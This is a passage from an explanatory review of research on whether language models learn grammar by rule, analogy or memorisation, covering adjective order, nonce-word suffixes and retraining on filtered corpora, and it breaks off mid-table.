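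The main tests used the Pythia models, all trained on a public corpus called The Pile. With context, accuracy rose from 85.0% for the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 91.7% for the largest (12 billion), but most of the gain came below 1 billion parameters. Above that size, the models became more confident but not much more accurate. Newer models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including OLMo 3 and Qwen3, scored between 89% and 91%.

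Because the corpus is public, Jumelet and colleagues didn't need a proxy. They got their counts from Infini-gram, a search tool that indexes a whole corpus so that users can quickly look up how often any sequence of words occurs, however long it is. For each phrase they compared the two orders in the same way as with the models:

$$\log \text{count}(\text{large wooden}) - \log \text{count}(\text{wooden large})$$

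They also compared counts for other parts of the phrase. The table gives the share of phrases for which each method picks the writer's order.

| Method | Writer's order |
|---|---|
| Which adjective is more frequent | 55.2% |
| Which adjective occurs more often before the noun | 60.6% |
| Which adjective occurs more often after the preceding word | 61.7% |
| How strongly each adjective is associated with the noun | 62.4% |
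| Which adjective is more subjective | 69.3% |
| Counts of the whole three-word phrase | 76.7% |
| Counts of the two adjectives together | 86.8% |
| Pythia-12B without context | 88.1% |
| Pythia-12B with context | 91.7% |

Counts of the two adjectives together do almost as well as the largest model does without context. The three-word counts do worse because many of the phrases don't occur in The Pile. The model's preferences also tend to be stronger where the adjective counts are more one-sided, with a Spearman correlation of 0.56. On their own, these results make frequency matching look like a nearly complete explanation, much as it did for the noun pairs.

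The two-word counts can't explain the effect of context. For 6.5% of the phrases, adding the rest of the sentence changed Pythia-12B's choice from the wrong order to the right one, and for about 3% it did the opposite. The sentence's own context raised the preference score in 65.1% of cases, compared with 39.6% for contexts taken from other sentences, so the model used information specific to the sentence. Some of this is frequency matching over short distances. Among the phrases that depended most on context, the word just before the pair occurred more often with the first adjective than with the second in 84.0% of cases. But adjectives much earlier in the sentence also influenced the model's preference, especially ones similar in meaning to the first adjective of the pair.

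Memorisation may have contributed to the context result. The Pile also contains Wikipedia and large collections of books, so Pythia may have trained on some of the test sentences, and a model that had memorised a sentence would do better when it saw the beginning. The overlap would also favour the adjective counts, because each shared sentence adds one to the count for the order the writer used.

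### Pairs the model had not yet seen

The clearest way to rule out frequency matching is to test pairs that never occur in The Pile, but there are only 39 of these among the 9,396 pairs (0.4%), too few for a useful test. Jumelet and colleagues considered looking elsewhere for more unseen pairs, but such pairs are so rare that it would be hard to tell which order is normal without asking many people.

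Jumelet and colleagues instead used Pythia's public snapshots (checkpoints) from earlier in training. The exact order in which the models received their training text is also public, so it is possible to work out what text a model had been trained on at each checkpoint. The researchers counted every adjective pair, batch by batch, in the first 10% of the training text, about 29 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, they sorted the pairs into those that had not yet occurred and those that had occurred once, two to ten times or more often. They kept only pairs whose swapped order had not occurred, so if a pair had not yet occurred, the model had been trained on neither order.

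Accuracy on the unseen pairs peaked at about 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. Because both orders of each pair had a count of zero, the model can't have memorised the answer from a test sentence or compared the frequencies of the two orders. It could still have used the frequencies of the individual adjectives, or of each adjective with the noun or the preceding word, but none of these gives the right order for more than 62% of the full set of phrases. Nobody has tested these frequencies in combination or on the unseen pairs alone, so the comparison isn't strict, though the gap is large.

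Later in training, accuracy on the unseen pairs fell. It would be easy to read this as a model giving up a general preference as it memorised more pairs, but the composition of the group changes too. Common pairs soon turn up in the training text and leave the unseen group, while the rare and odd ones stay. Suppose that at one checkpoint the group has 800 easy pairs, of which the model gets 90% right, and 200 hard ones, of which it gets 60% right. Its accuracy is 84%. At a later checkpoint only 100 of the easy pairs and 150 of the hard ones are still unseen. The model is exactly as good at each kind as before, but its accuracy is now

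$$\frac{100 \times 0.9 + 150 \times 0.6}{250} = 72\%$$

Jumelet and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the fall. A direct check would be to take the pairs still unseen at the last of these checkpoints and track accuracy on those same pairs from the start. If accuracy stayed level, the difficulty of the pairs would explain the fall, but if it dropped, the model itself must have changed.

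The model was more accurate on pairs it had seen once than on unseen pairs, but when Jumelet and colleagues followed individual pairs, they found no clear effect of the first encounter. At least part of the difference in accuracy may arise because pairs that occur once are more ordinary than pairs that never occur.

### How both results can be true

A model can follow counts closely and still have a general preference. Imagine a learner that treats its general preference as if it were a small number of extra observations:

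$$\text{estimate for } AB = \frac{\text{count}(AB) + k\,g}{\text{count}(AB) + \text{count}(BA) + k}$$

Here g is the probability of the order AB according to the general preference, and k is the number of observations that the preference is worth. If g is 0.8 and k is 10, the estimate for an unseen pair is 0.8, which is the general preference alone. If the learner has seen AB once and BA twice, the estimate is 9/13, or 0.69, which still favours AB. If it has seen AB 10 times and BA 990 times, the estimate is about 0.02, and the general preference has almost no effect.

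If every pair in the test has thousands of occurrences, this learner's answers will follow the counts almost perfectly, and a regression will find no effect of g, even though the learner's answers on unseen pairs depend entirely on g. An overall score can also easily hide whether a model has a general preference. Among the 9,396 adjective phrases, only 39 pairs never occur in The Pile. If Pythia had no general preference and guessed on those 39, it would score only about 0.2 percentage points lower than a model that got them all right.

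The learner also behaves much like Morgan and Levy's participants, who relied on general preferences for new pairs and on experience for common ones. On this view, models and people could have the same kind of knowledge and differ mainly in how much text they have seen. But the GPT-2 results are hard to explain this way. If GPT-2 had seen the rarest noun pairs about 20 times, a general preference worth 10 observations would still make up a third of the estimate, and Houghton and colleagues found no sign of it. The preference may be worth far fewer observations, or GPT-2 may not have learned it. With 594 pairs and two overlapping predictors, the regression may also have missed a modest effect.

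Nouns and adjectives may also differ in how predictable their order is. "Wooden" stands next to the noun in nearly any pair of adjectives, so a model trained on many pairs containing it can predict its place in a new one. A noun's place depends much more on its partner. "Women", for example, comes second in "men and women" and first in "women and children". Noun order also follows many general tendencies, which often conflict, and many common noun pairs are fixed phrases that a speaker can learn whole. A general ordering preference would therefore help a model less with nouns than with adjectives.

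The studies also set different standards for a general preference. Houghton and colleagues looked only for the preference in Morgan and Levy's formula, whereas in the adjective study, success on unseen pairs counts as generalisation whatever the model relied on. The adjective results would look less impressive under the stricter standard. Subjectivity predicts the writer's order for 69.3% of phrases, but its correlation with the strength of Pythia-12B's preferences is only 0.07. Someone who had tested only for an effect of subjectivity might have concluded that Pythia has no general preference for adjective order.

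The unseen adjective pairs don't establish a rule, either. Each pair was new, but its adjectives were mostly familiar. A learner could record how often each adjective comes first in a pair and order "large" and "wooden" by comparing their records, without any knowledge of size or material as classes. An exemplar model could also order "large wooden" by its similarity to "big wooden" and "large metal". Researchers can rule out such records by removing the phrases a model could build them from. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, trained models on text without any noun phrases containing multiple modifiers. The models still preferred orders like "two fluffy dogs" to "fluffy two dogs" in 70% to 76% of test items.

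### The missing comparison with people

As in the article test, the "correct" answer in the adjective study is one writer's choice. Jumelet and colleagues describe the writer's order as a stand-in for the normal one and accept that preferences vary with context. Accuracy dropped sharply for pairs that occur in both orders in The Pile, as we would expect if many of the "errors" on those pairs were acceptable alternatives. It is therefore unclear how far above 91.7% a model could score, or how well a person would guess the writer's order.

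There are also no detailed data on how people combine memory and general preferences when they order adjectives. Jumelet and colleagues note that a model could in principle generalise more than people do. Without the human data, Pythia's close match with the corpus counts isn't evidence that it relies on memory more than people do.

For noun pairs, those human data already exist, but a test of models on new pairs is missing. Researchers could give an OLMo model Morgan and Levy's 42 new pairs, in the sentences that the participants read, and use Infini-gram to check that the pairs don't occur in its training text. Even "bishops and seamstresses" would need checking, because Morgan and Levy's article, online since 2016, prints that pair in both orders.

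## Invented words: forming nouns in -ity and -ness

Researchers can avoid checking the training corpus by using nonce words (invented words), as Berko did with "wug", because an invented word does not appear there. A model can still handle the word either by applying a rule or by copying the most similar words in its training data, and where grammar is regular both methods give the same answer. For example, a model could produce the plural "wugs" by adding -s or by copying "bugs", "mugs" and "rugs".

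Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) therefore chose a less regular part of English in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*. Speakers turn adjectives into nouns with -ity ("sensitivity") or -ness ("selfishness"), and some groups of adjectives take both endings. They conclude that GPT-J, an open next-word model with 6 billion parameters, forms these nouns by analogy and not by rule.

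### Four groups of adjectives

GPT-J was trained on The Pile, the same public corpus as the Pythia models, so Hofmann and colleagues could count the -ity and -ness nouns in its training data. The table counts each different noun once, however often it occurs.

| Adjective ending | Nouns in -ity | Nouns in -ness | Share of the commoner suffix | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 | 1,034 | 91% -ity | tegornable |
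| -ish | 0 | 1,502 | 100% -ness | friquish |
| -ive | 4,508 | 2,438 | 65% -ity | cormasive |
| -ous | 1,372 | 2,450 | 64% -ness | momogorous |

A program generated 50 invented adjectives for each ending by chaining pairs of letters from real adjectives with that ending. Hofmann and colleagues checked that The Pile contained neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns. Some are still very close to a real word, which gives a model an obvious word to copy. "Suspibious" is one letter away from "suspicious", and "exhauctive" is one letter away from "exhaustive".

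The researchers used 12 prompts, such as "Turn the given adjective into a noun" followed by the adjective, or just "Noun:". GPT-J processes rare words in pieces, so they added up the log probabilities of each noun's pieces. They counted the noun with the higher total as GPT-J's choice.

### A rule model and an exemplar model

To find out how GPT-J made these choices, Hofmann and colleagues trained two much simpler programs on the adjectives and nouns in The Pile and compared their choices with GPT-J's. Each program had two versions. The type version counts every noun once, and the token version counts every occurrence, so common nouns have more influence. ("Token" here means one occurrence of a word, not a piece of text.)

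The rule model, the Minimal Generalization Learner, starts with pairs such as "active" and "activity" or "sensitive" and "sensitivity". It treats each pair as a rule for one word, then merges rules by keeping what the words have in common, which here gives "add -ity after -tive". Each rule's reliability score is based on the share of matching adjectives that take its suffix, and is lowered if few adjectives match. For a new adjective, the model applies only the most reliable rule that fits.

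The exemplar model, the Generalized Context Model, forms no rules. It stores all the pairs and compares a new adjective x with every stored adjective j. In the model's standard form, the support for a suffix is

$$S(\text{suffix} \mid x) = \sum_{j} N_j \, e^{-d(x,j)/s}$$

where the sum runs over the stored adjectives that have a noun with that suffix. The distance d(x, j) measures how different the two adjectives sound, and s sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. N is 1 in the type version and the noun's number of occurrences in the token version. The suffix with more support wins.

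The two models can predict different nouns, as they do for "pepulative". Both versions of the rule model predict "pepulativity", because "add -ity after -tive" is the most reliable rule that fits. Stored adjectives in -lative also favour -ity, with 88 nouns in -ity and 27 in -ness. But one of the stored adjectives closest to "pepulative" is "manipulative", and The Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times.

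A simplified calculation shows how this changes the exemplar model's answer. Suppose "manipulative" has a similarity of 0.5 to "pepulative", and all the other adjectives in -lative have a similarity of 0.1. In the type version, the support is

$$S(\text{-ity}) = 0.5 + 87 \times 0.1 = 9.2 \qquad S(\text{-ness}) = 0.5 + 26 \times 0.1 = 3.1$$

For the token version, suppose that each of the other nouns occurs 50 times:

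$$S(\text{-ity}) = 26 \times 0.5 + 87 \times 50 \times 0.1 = 448$$

$$S(\text{-ness}) = 1544 \times 0.5 + 26 \times 50 \times 0.1 = 902$$

The real models gave the same results, -ity for the type version and -ness for the token version. GPT-J also chose "pepulativeness". But the result depends on s. "Relativity" is a very common word, and it could outweigh "manipulativeness" if similarity fell off slowly enough.

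### How well each model matched GPT-J

The table shows how often each model made the same choice as GPT-J, averaged over the 12 prompts. Guessing would give 50%.

| Adjective ending | Rule model, types | Rule model, tokens | Exemplar model, types | Exemplar model, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
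| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The regular endings can't distinguish between the two explanations, because every version always chose -ity after -able and -ness after -ish. GPT-J itself was slightly less regular, producing "turgeishity" and "prienishity" with one of the prompts, although The Pile has no noun in -ishity.

The rule and exemplar models made the same prediction only 54% of the time for invented adjectives in -ive and -ous, so these words help distinguish between the two models. The token version of the exemplar model matched GPT-J best for both endings, which is the main evidence that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy.

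For -ive, however, the exemplar model leads the token version of the rule model by only 2.6 percentage points, or about one word in 50, and the difference is not statistically significant. In the type versions, the rule model matched GPT-J more closely for both endings. Comparing exemplars therefore improves the match only when the model also uses word frequencies. Even the best version leaves about 30% of GPT-J's choices unexplained. Part of this may be due to the prompts, because GPT-J's answer can change from one prompt to another, while the fitted models give one answer per word.

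### Word frequency as evidence against a pure rule

The regular endings might still follow a rule, while only the variable ones depend on analogy, much as Pinker and his allies argued about the past tense. Hofmann and colleagues tested this possibility using real adjectives.

The first test was whether GPT-J had memorised individual nouns. Across 48,995 adjectives with ten different endings, it preferred whichever of the -ity and -ness forms was more common in The Pile 89.5% of the time. The figure was 99.9% for adjectives in -less and still 84.2% for those in -ive, where the ending alone is a poor guide to which form is more common.

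They then selected adjectives for which The Pile contains only one of the two nouns, and measured GPT-J's confidence in that noun:

$$\text{confidence} = \log P(\text{noun in The Pile}) - \log P(\text{noun not in The Pile})$$

GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred over 100 times than about those that occurred ten times or less, for all ten adjective endings and all 12 prompts. If the model simply applied a rule, such as adding -ness to every adjective in -ish, a noun's frequency should not matter, because the rule would form the noun afresh each time. The relative increase in confidence was smallest for the most regular endings. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to analogy, because a noun's own frequency adds little when all the similar words take -ness.

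Simple arithmetic could produce some of that pattern. Suppose that being common adds 2 to the confidence for any noun. This is a 20% increase for an ending whose rare nouns have a confidence of 10, but a 100% increase for one whose rare nouns have a confidence of 2. The relative effect would then be smaller for regular endings even if frequency had the same absolute effect for every ending.

The frequency effect is good evidence that GPT-J stores information about regular nouns, and it counts against a pure rule, under which the model would store nothing about regular forms. But a model could store familiar nouns and also have a rule for new ones, much as the imaginary learner in the discussion of word order combined counts with a general preference. Such a model would be more confident about common nouns and still apply the rule to "friquish". The test on real words can't exclude this possibility,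 and for regular endings the test on invented words can't either.

### Comparison with annotators

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. Each person judged half of the 200 words, which gave 11 answers per word. The researchers put the same choices to GPT-4 as direct questions, because its probabilities were not available. The table gives the share of words on which each model agreed with the annotators' majority.

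| Adjective ending | Rule model, types | Rule model, tokens | Exemplar model, types | Exemplar model, tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| -ish | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| -ive | 72.0% | 68.0% | 76.0% | 70.0% | 63.2% | 44.0% |
| -ous | 56.0% | 52.0% | 64.0% | 52.0% | 50.3% | 40.0% |

The type version of the exemplar model came closest to people, and GPT-4 was furthest from them on the variable endings. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that people and language models both use analogy, but people give each known word about equal weight while the models give more weight to common words. On this view, "manipulativeness" counts for a person as one example of a noun in -ness, however often they have heard it.

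The annotators barely agreed on the variable endings, -ive and -ous. Agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.096 for -ive and 0.054 for -ous, compared with 0.899 for -ish and 0.587 for -able, according to the supporting data in Hofmann and colleagues' 2024 preprint. All 11 annotators chose "rebelorousness", but for many words in -ous, different annotators could easily have produced a different majority. GPT-4's 40% is 20 words out of 50, and 50 coin tosses would give 20 or fewer heads about one time in ten. In the type versions, the exemplar model beats the rule model by two words for -ive and four for -ous. The annotators all had degrees, and -ity after -ous was more common in their answers than in The Pile.

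A separate comparison, using 2,835 rare English words and an older set of familiarity ratings, gives firmer evidence that people treat words differently from GPT-J. People find rare words like "precancellation" more familiar if they can recognise the parts. GPT-J gave such words slightly lower probabilities than rare words without recognisable parts, and its probabilities followed word frequency much more closely than the human ratings did.

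### Other rules and other kinds of analogy

The fitted programs are only one example each of a rule theory and an analogy theory, and they are not entirely opposed. *Children's Acquisition of the English Past‐Tense* uses the same rule learner to measure "structured" similarity. The learner's many small rules group words that share a particular sound pattern, while the exemplar model allows words to be similar in any way. A rule could also be narrow enough to work like an analogy, such as "add -ness after -pulative", which would cover "manipulative" and little else.

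The rule model in the study always applies its single most reliable rule. A probabilistic version could combine all the rules that fit, as Morgan and Levy's formula does with tendencies in word order, and give more weight to rules based on common words. For "pepulative", a narrow rule based on "manipulativeness" could then outweigh the broad rule for -tive. Hofmann and colleagues did not test such a model. It might match GPT-J as well as the exemplar model does, since the exemplar model's lead is under five percentage points for both endings. A simpler probabilistic rule, such as "-ity after -ive 65% of the time", treats every adjective in -ive alike, so it would do worse if GPT-J's choices vary systematically between words.

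Some theories use neither explicit rules nor stored examples. *Modeling Morphology With Linear Discriminative Learning* describes one in which a network learns to convert a word's form into a meaning, then uses that meaning to produce other forms of the word. For an invented word, the network first has to estimate a meaning from the form. Hofmann and colleagues' two fitted models do not use meaning.

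The evidence for analogy is also weaker for GPT-4 than for GPT-J. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training text, so the study compared GPT-4 with exemplar and rule models trained on The Pile. For -ous, the token versions of these two models matched 40 and 38 of GPT-4's 50 choices. For -ive, they matched 25 and 24, no better than chance. The University of Oxford's press release, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'*, therefore claims more than these figures support.

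### Invented words that models read in pieces

A person reads "pepulative" as a word with a familiar ending, but a language model may split it into pieces that don't match its structure. GPT-J's probability for a noun is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so the number and choice of pieces could favour one suffix for reasons unrelated to rules or analogy. Hofmann and colleagues do not correct for this possible bias.

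Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, suggest that the way models split words into pieces may explain why they handle invented Italian words differently from people. GPT-4o splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", an Italian ending for small things, but splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe". In one experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words was closer in meaning. Five language models matched individual speakers' choices 48.5% to 58.8% of the time, depending on the model and prompt. fastText, an older program that represents a word by all its overlapping letter sequences, matched 66.3%.

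fastText had an advantage, because the experiment's designers had used its own similarity scores to select the words. The speakers also disagreed so much that even a model that always gave the majority's answer would match only about 70% of individual choices. When the task was reversed, with one invented word and two real ones to choose from, the best language model scored 59.7% and fastText 58.1%. Chen and colleagues did not change how the models split words, so tokenisation remains only a possible cause.

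Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, avoided the problem by inventing whole tokens instead of spellings. They studied the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the sound of the next word, in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on the lists of numbers that represent tokens in each model, to separate words that follow "a" from words that follow "an". The training words were all ones whose first letter gives the right answer. The classifier then correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions such as "hour" and "university", so the lists contain information about sound as well as spelling.

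Kim and Lee next made 500 artificial tokens whose lists resembled those of real words, and varied only the component that the classifier had identified. As this component changed, the models switched from "a" to "an" before the same artificial token. This is closer to a rule than anything in the -ity and -ness study, because a single property controls the choice regardless of which words the token otherwise resembles. Kim and Lee call the behaviour "rule-like" but do not claim that the models contain a symbolic rule. An exemplar model that compared words only by their first sound would behave the same way.

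### Restrictions that newer models do not extend

Models released since GPT-4 still have difficulty with some invented words. English speakers say "the cat that was asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", although "the sleeping cat" is fine. The same restriction applies to "afraid", "awake" and several other adjectives that begin with a-. One explanation is preemption, in which speakers avoid a form because they keep encountering a different one where they would expect the first.

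*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models extend this restriction to invented adjectives such as "asneld". The models chose between "the asneld cat" and "the cat that was asneld", and were given the same two options for control adjectives such as "blelming". The table shows how often models and humans put the adjective before the noun. The human figures come from a 2011 experiment by Boyd and Goldberg.

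| | Real a-adjectives | Real controls | Invented a-adjectives | Invented controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |

All three models followed the restriction with real adjectives. With invented ones, people still put a-adjectives before the noun less often than control adjectives, by 26 percentage points, while GPT-5.4 did so 10 points more often. That difference is only four of the 40 test items, so it doesn't show a reversed preference, but there is no sign of the human one. When Bonial and colleagues asked directly, the models could tell the two groups of invented adjectives apart almost perfectly, so they could recognise the class without applying its restriction.

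Analogy could lead to the same failure. "Asneld" resembles "asleep", but many other adjectives beginning with "a", such as "angry" and "active", freely go before nouns. The comparison with people is also uneven, because Boyd and Goldberg's participants produced their own sentences while the models chose between two given sentences.

The models did better when the restriction depended on meaning. English speakers can say "sold her sister the document" but tend to avoid "pulled her sister the document". After four sentences introducing an invented verb, GPT-5.4 preferred this word order for 32.5% of items when the verb meant a kind of selling or giving, and for 20% when it meant a kind of pulling or carrying. The figures for real verbs were 37.5% and 15%. In another test, larger models mostly accepted "sipped the glempkit" after learning from context that a glempkit was a container, as people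 accept "drank the bottle". Qwen3-32B preferred this to the reverse, a substance treated as a container, in 85% of items and GPT-5.4 in 75%, compared with 94% for two annotators.

The evidence that models learn such restrictions is stronger for real verbs. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured how much lower a probability 14 models gave sentences like "She donated the library the books" than the usual "She donated the books to the library". For one 7-billion-parameter model, the differences for 80 verbs correlated at 0.79 with people's preferences. These differences also depended more on how common the competing form was than on how common the verb was overall. The corpus contains no uses of an invented verb or adjective, so a model has to infer the restriction from other words. Bonial and colleagues never showed the models "asneld" in an acceptable position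 before testing it. In Boyd and Goldberg's second experiment, one or two such examples were enough to strengthen people's avoidance of the other position.

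## Removing a construction from the training text and training again

Using an invented word guarantees that a test item was not in the model's training text. Researchers can get the same guarantee for real English by deleting every example of a construction from the training text and training a new model on the rest. If the new model still handles the construction, it learned to do so without those examples.

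Comparing a model's output with annotators' answers or with word counts can't establish what in the training text caused that output. A common construction usually contains common words and has related constructions that are also common, so a correlation between its frequency and the model's answers doesn't show which of these the model learned from. Retraining makes it possible to change one of them in the training text and keep the others. This applies the logic of counterfactual memorisation to a whole construction instead of a single passage.

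Strictly, the conclusion holds only for the retrained model. The original model was trained on the examples and may have relied on them, even if a model can learn the construction without them. Linguists call examples of the construction itself direct evidence, and other sentences that provide information about it indirect evidence.

### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" normally goes with singular nouns and numbers normally come before adjectives. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed this construction from BabyLM, a 100-million-word corpus meant to match the amount of language a person hears while growing up.

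A program labelled each word's part of speech, and a search pattern picked out the sequence of article, adjective, number and plural noun. To see what the pattern missed, Misra and Mahowald ran a much looser search, checked the results by hand and revised the pattern. In the last batch, the pattern caught 17 of 18 examples, and the one it missed looked like a typing error. In all, the pattern found 2,448 examples, in about 0.02% of the corpus's utterances.

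They then trained 12-layer next-word transformers with and without these examples, three times each. They replaced the removed text with repeats of other text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

The test used 2,027 phrases that people had found clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. Each had four faulty versions, along the lines of "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The score for a phrase of length ℓ was

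$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\ell} \log \frac{P_{\text{model}}(\text{phrase} \mid \text{preceding words})}{P_{\text{single words}}(\text{phrase})}$$

where the lower probability depends only on how common each word is. A model passed an item if it scored the correct phrase above all four faulty ones.

Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the items, and models that had never seen the construction passed 47%. A model that scored the five versions of a phrase at random would rank the correct one first 20% of the time, so 47% is still far above chance. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent even though all four involve the same correct phrase. Models based on two-word and four-word sequences passed none of the items, so short n-grams don't explain the result.

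In another version of the corpus, Misra and Mahowald rewrote the examples in an impossible order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this version passed only 37% of the items for the impossible order, which they had seen, and about 43% for the real order, which they had not. The rest of the English in the corpus evidently supports the real order but not the impossible one.

This version also helps test whether examples missed by the search could have taught the models the construction. Misra and Mahowald assumed that their search had missed as many as 300, and trained models on a corpus with 300 examples in an impossible order. If 300 examples were enough to teach a construction, these models should have become better at the impossible order and worse at the real one, but their scores hardly changed.

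### Removing the related phrases as well

Misra and Mahowald next removed phrases from which the models might have learned the construction indirectly. The table shows how the scores of correct phrases changed when the construction itself was also missing.

| Also removed | Example | Utterances affected | Further fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same phrase with another determiner | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | Almost none |
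| "A few", "a couple", "a dozen" with a plural | a few plums | 55,373 | Among the largest |
| All plural measures treated as singular | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 | Among the largest |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" or "an" | | 571,874 | Among the largest |

Removing the same amount of random text did less damage than the removal in the last row. The models therefore seem to have learned part of the construction from phrases like "a few days", which also combine "a" with a plural noun.

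The effect in the last row is closer to frequency matching. In BabyLM, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, which favours "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". The four-word model also reacted to the change in that row, but it hardly reacted to the loss of "a few days".

These experiments rule out memorisation of the construction, but not analogy. A model could accept "a beautiful five days" because it resembles "a few days", just as it could form an invented noun by copying a similar one. Examples of the construction itself also helped. Removing related constructions did less harm when the 2,448 examples stayed in the training text. When only half of them stayed, the models usually did better with the half that had more varied adjectives and nouns.

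### "Give her the ball" and "give the ball to her"

Some constructions have two acceptable forms, so researchers can ask where a preference for one form comes from. English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first, so they say "gave it to the boy who signed up for class" and hardly ever "gave the boy who signed up for class it". They also tend to put people before things. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model learns these preferences from sentences about giving (datives) or from English in general, in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*.

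They used about 88 million words of BabyLM, which contained 66,822 datives, and trained three models of about 125 million parameters on each version of the corpus. In one version, every dative occurred in both forms, so that datives as a group showed no preference for putting short phrases or people first. In another, they switched every dative to its other form. They also made a version with no datives, and another that also excluded all other sentences in which two phrases follow the verb, such as "sprayed the paint on the wall".

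The test used 2,000 datives in both forms. The table shows how relative length affected the models' choices, as a regression coefficient. A negative coefficient means the models favoured the order with the shorter phrase first.

| Training text | Effect of length |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.174 |
| Every dative in both forms | −0.081 |
| Every dative in the opposite form | −0.012 (no clear effect) |
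| No datives | −0.048 |
| No verbs followed by two phrases | −0.056 |

The preference for short phrases weakened without direct evidence, but it remained. The correlation was −0.43 with the unchanged text, −0.33 with balanced datives and −0.24 with no datives. Almost 67,000 reversed datives only cancelled the preference, so something else in the corpus must have counteracted them.

Yao and colleagues tested whether the length preference in datives could come from the general word order of English. They started with a corpus that had no verbs followed by two phrases, then rearranged every sentence by sorting the parts that depend on each word by length. With short parts first, the effect of length on datives was −0.064. It was −0.017 with the parts in random order and 0.010 with long parts first, and neither value differs clearly from zero. When they put long parts first and also moved each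 phrase's main word to the end, as in Japanese, the preference reversed to 0.055. So a model can learn a general tendency about length and apply it to a construction it has never seen. This fits the definition of abstraction, though part of the effect could come from particular words, since short phrases are often pronouns and sequences like "threw it" remain common in text without datives.

The result for people and things is much weaker. Houghton and colleagues cite the study to show that models learn both preferences without direct evidence, but even the models trained on unchanged text had no clear general preference for putting people first. The order they preferred depended on the verb. They favoured "write me a letter" but also "leave it to me", which puts the thing first.

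To estimate how many datives their filter had missed, Yao and colleagues read 4,000 of the remaining utterances and found one. At that rate, the full 9 million utterances would contain 2,250 missed datives, so the team added 2,250 reversed datives to offset them. This figure is a central estimate, although they call it a conservative upper bound. Finding one dative in 4,000 utterances is also compatible with a true total of over 10,000, or about a sixth of the datives in the unchanged corpus. Missed datives could therefore explain part of the surviving preference, though probably not most of it.

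### Fifteen points of grammar

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the method more widely in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. They chose 15 points of grammar from BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. For each point, they removed its examples from a Wikipedia corpus of about 83 million words and trained new models. The doctoral thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which includes this study, describes the effect of filtering on the models' grammaticality judgements as "quite low".

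Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the sentences that make this possible. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a model's preference for the grammatical sentence, without retraining for each one. For each of the same 15 points, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that the filter had not caught, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained again.

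Accuracy fell further than it did when random sentences of the same length with similarly common words were removed. The difference ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. For the five points of grammar that had enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples lowered accuracy less than removing 60,000 indirect ones.

The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentence than random sentences did, but they were much more likely to share part of its structure. One example was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," which was influential for a test sentence in which "themselves" must refer to "a lot of patients" and not to something nearer. The small overlap in vocabulary makes analogy based on shared words less plausible, but a model could still compare sentences by structure. Dai and colleagues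 did not check by hand how many direct examples the filters missed, so some could be among the influential sentences.

Language models don't always learn grammar from indirect evidence. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) reports the opposite procedure, in which researchers added invented words to the training text. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the models learned from direct examples, such as an invented word followed by "loves herself", but failed when other words came in between, as in an invented word followed by "helping the child loves herself".

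A model may also score above chance by using simple frequencies. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, removed the direct evidence for four points of grammar from corpora of 10 to 50 million words, much of it speech. Their transformers scored above 50% on all four. But with 50 million words, they chose correctly between questions like "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and faulty versions only 53.8% of the time, compared with 56.9% for a model based on five-word sequences. The evidence for generalisation is stronger for sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself", where the transformers scored 65.1% and the five-word model 43.1%. Restoring the direct evidence at its natural rate made no consistent difference.

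### Models trained on more text

All these experiments used small models, because each version of the corpus requires training a new model. Sindlinger and colleagues trained two sizes of GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removing four points of grammar in turn. The table shows the accuracy of the largest models; guessing would give 50%.

| Point of grammar | Example | Full corpus | Examples removed |
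|---|---|---|---|
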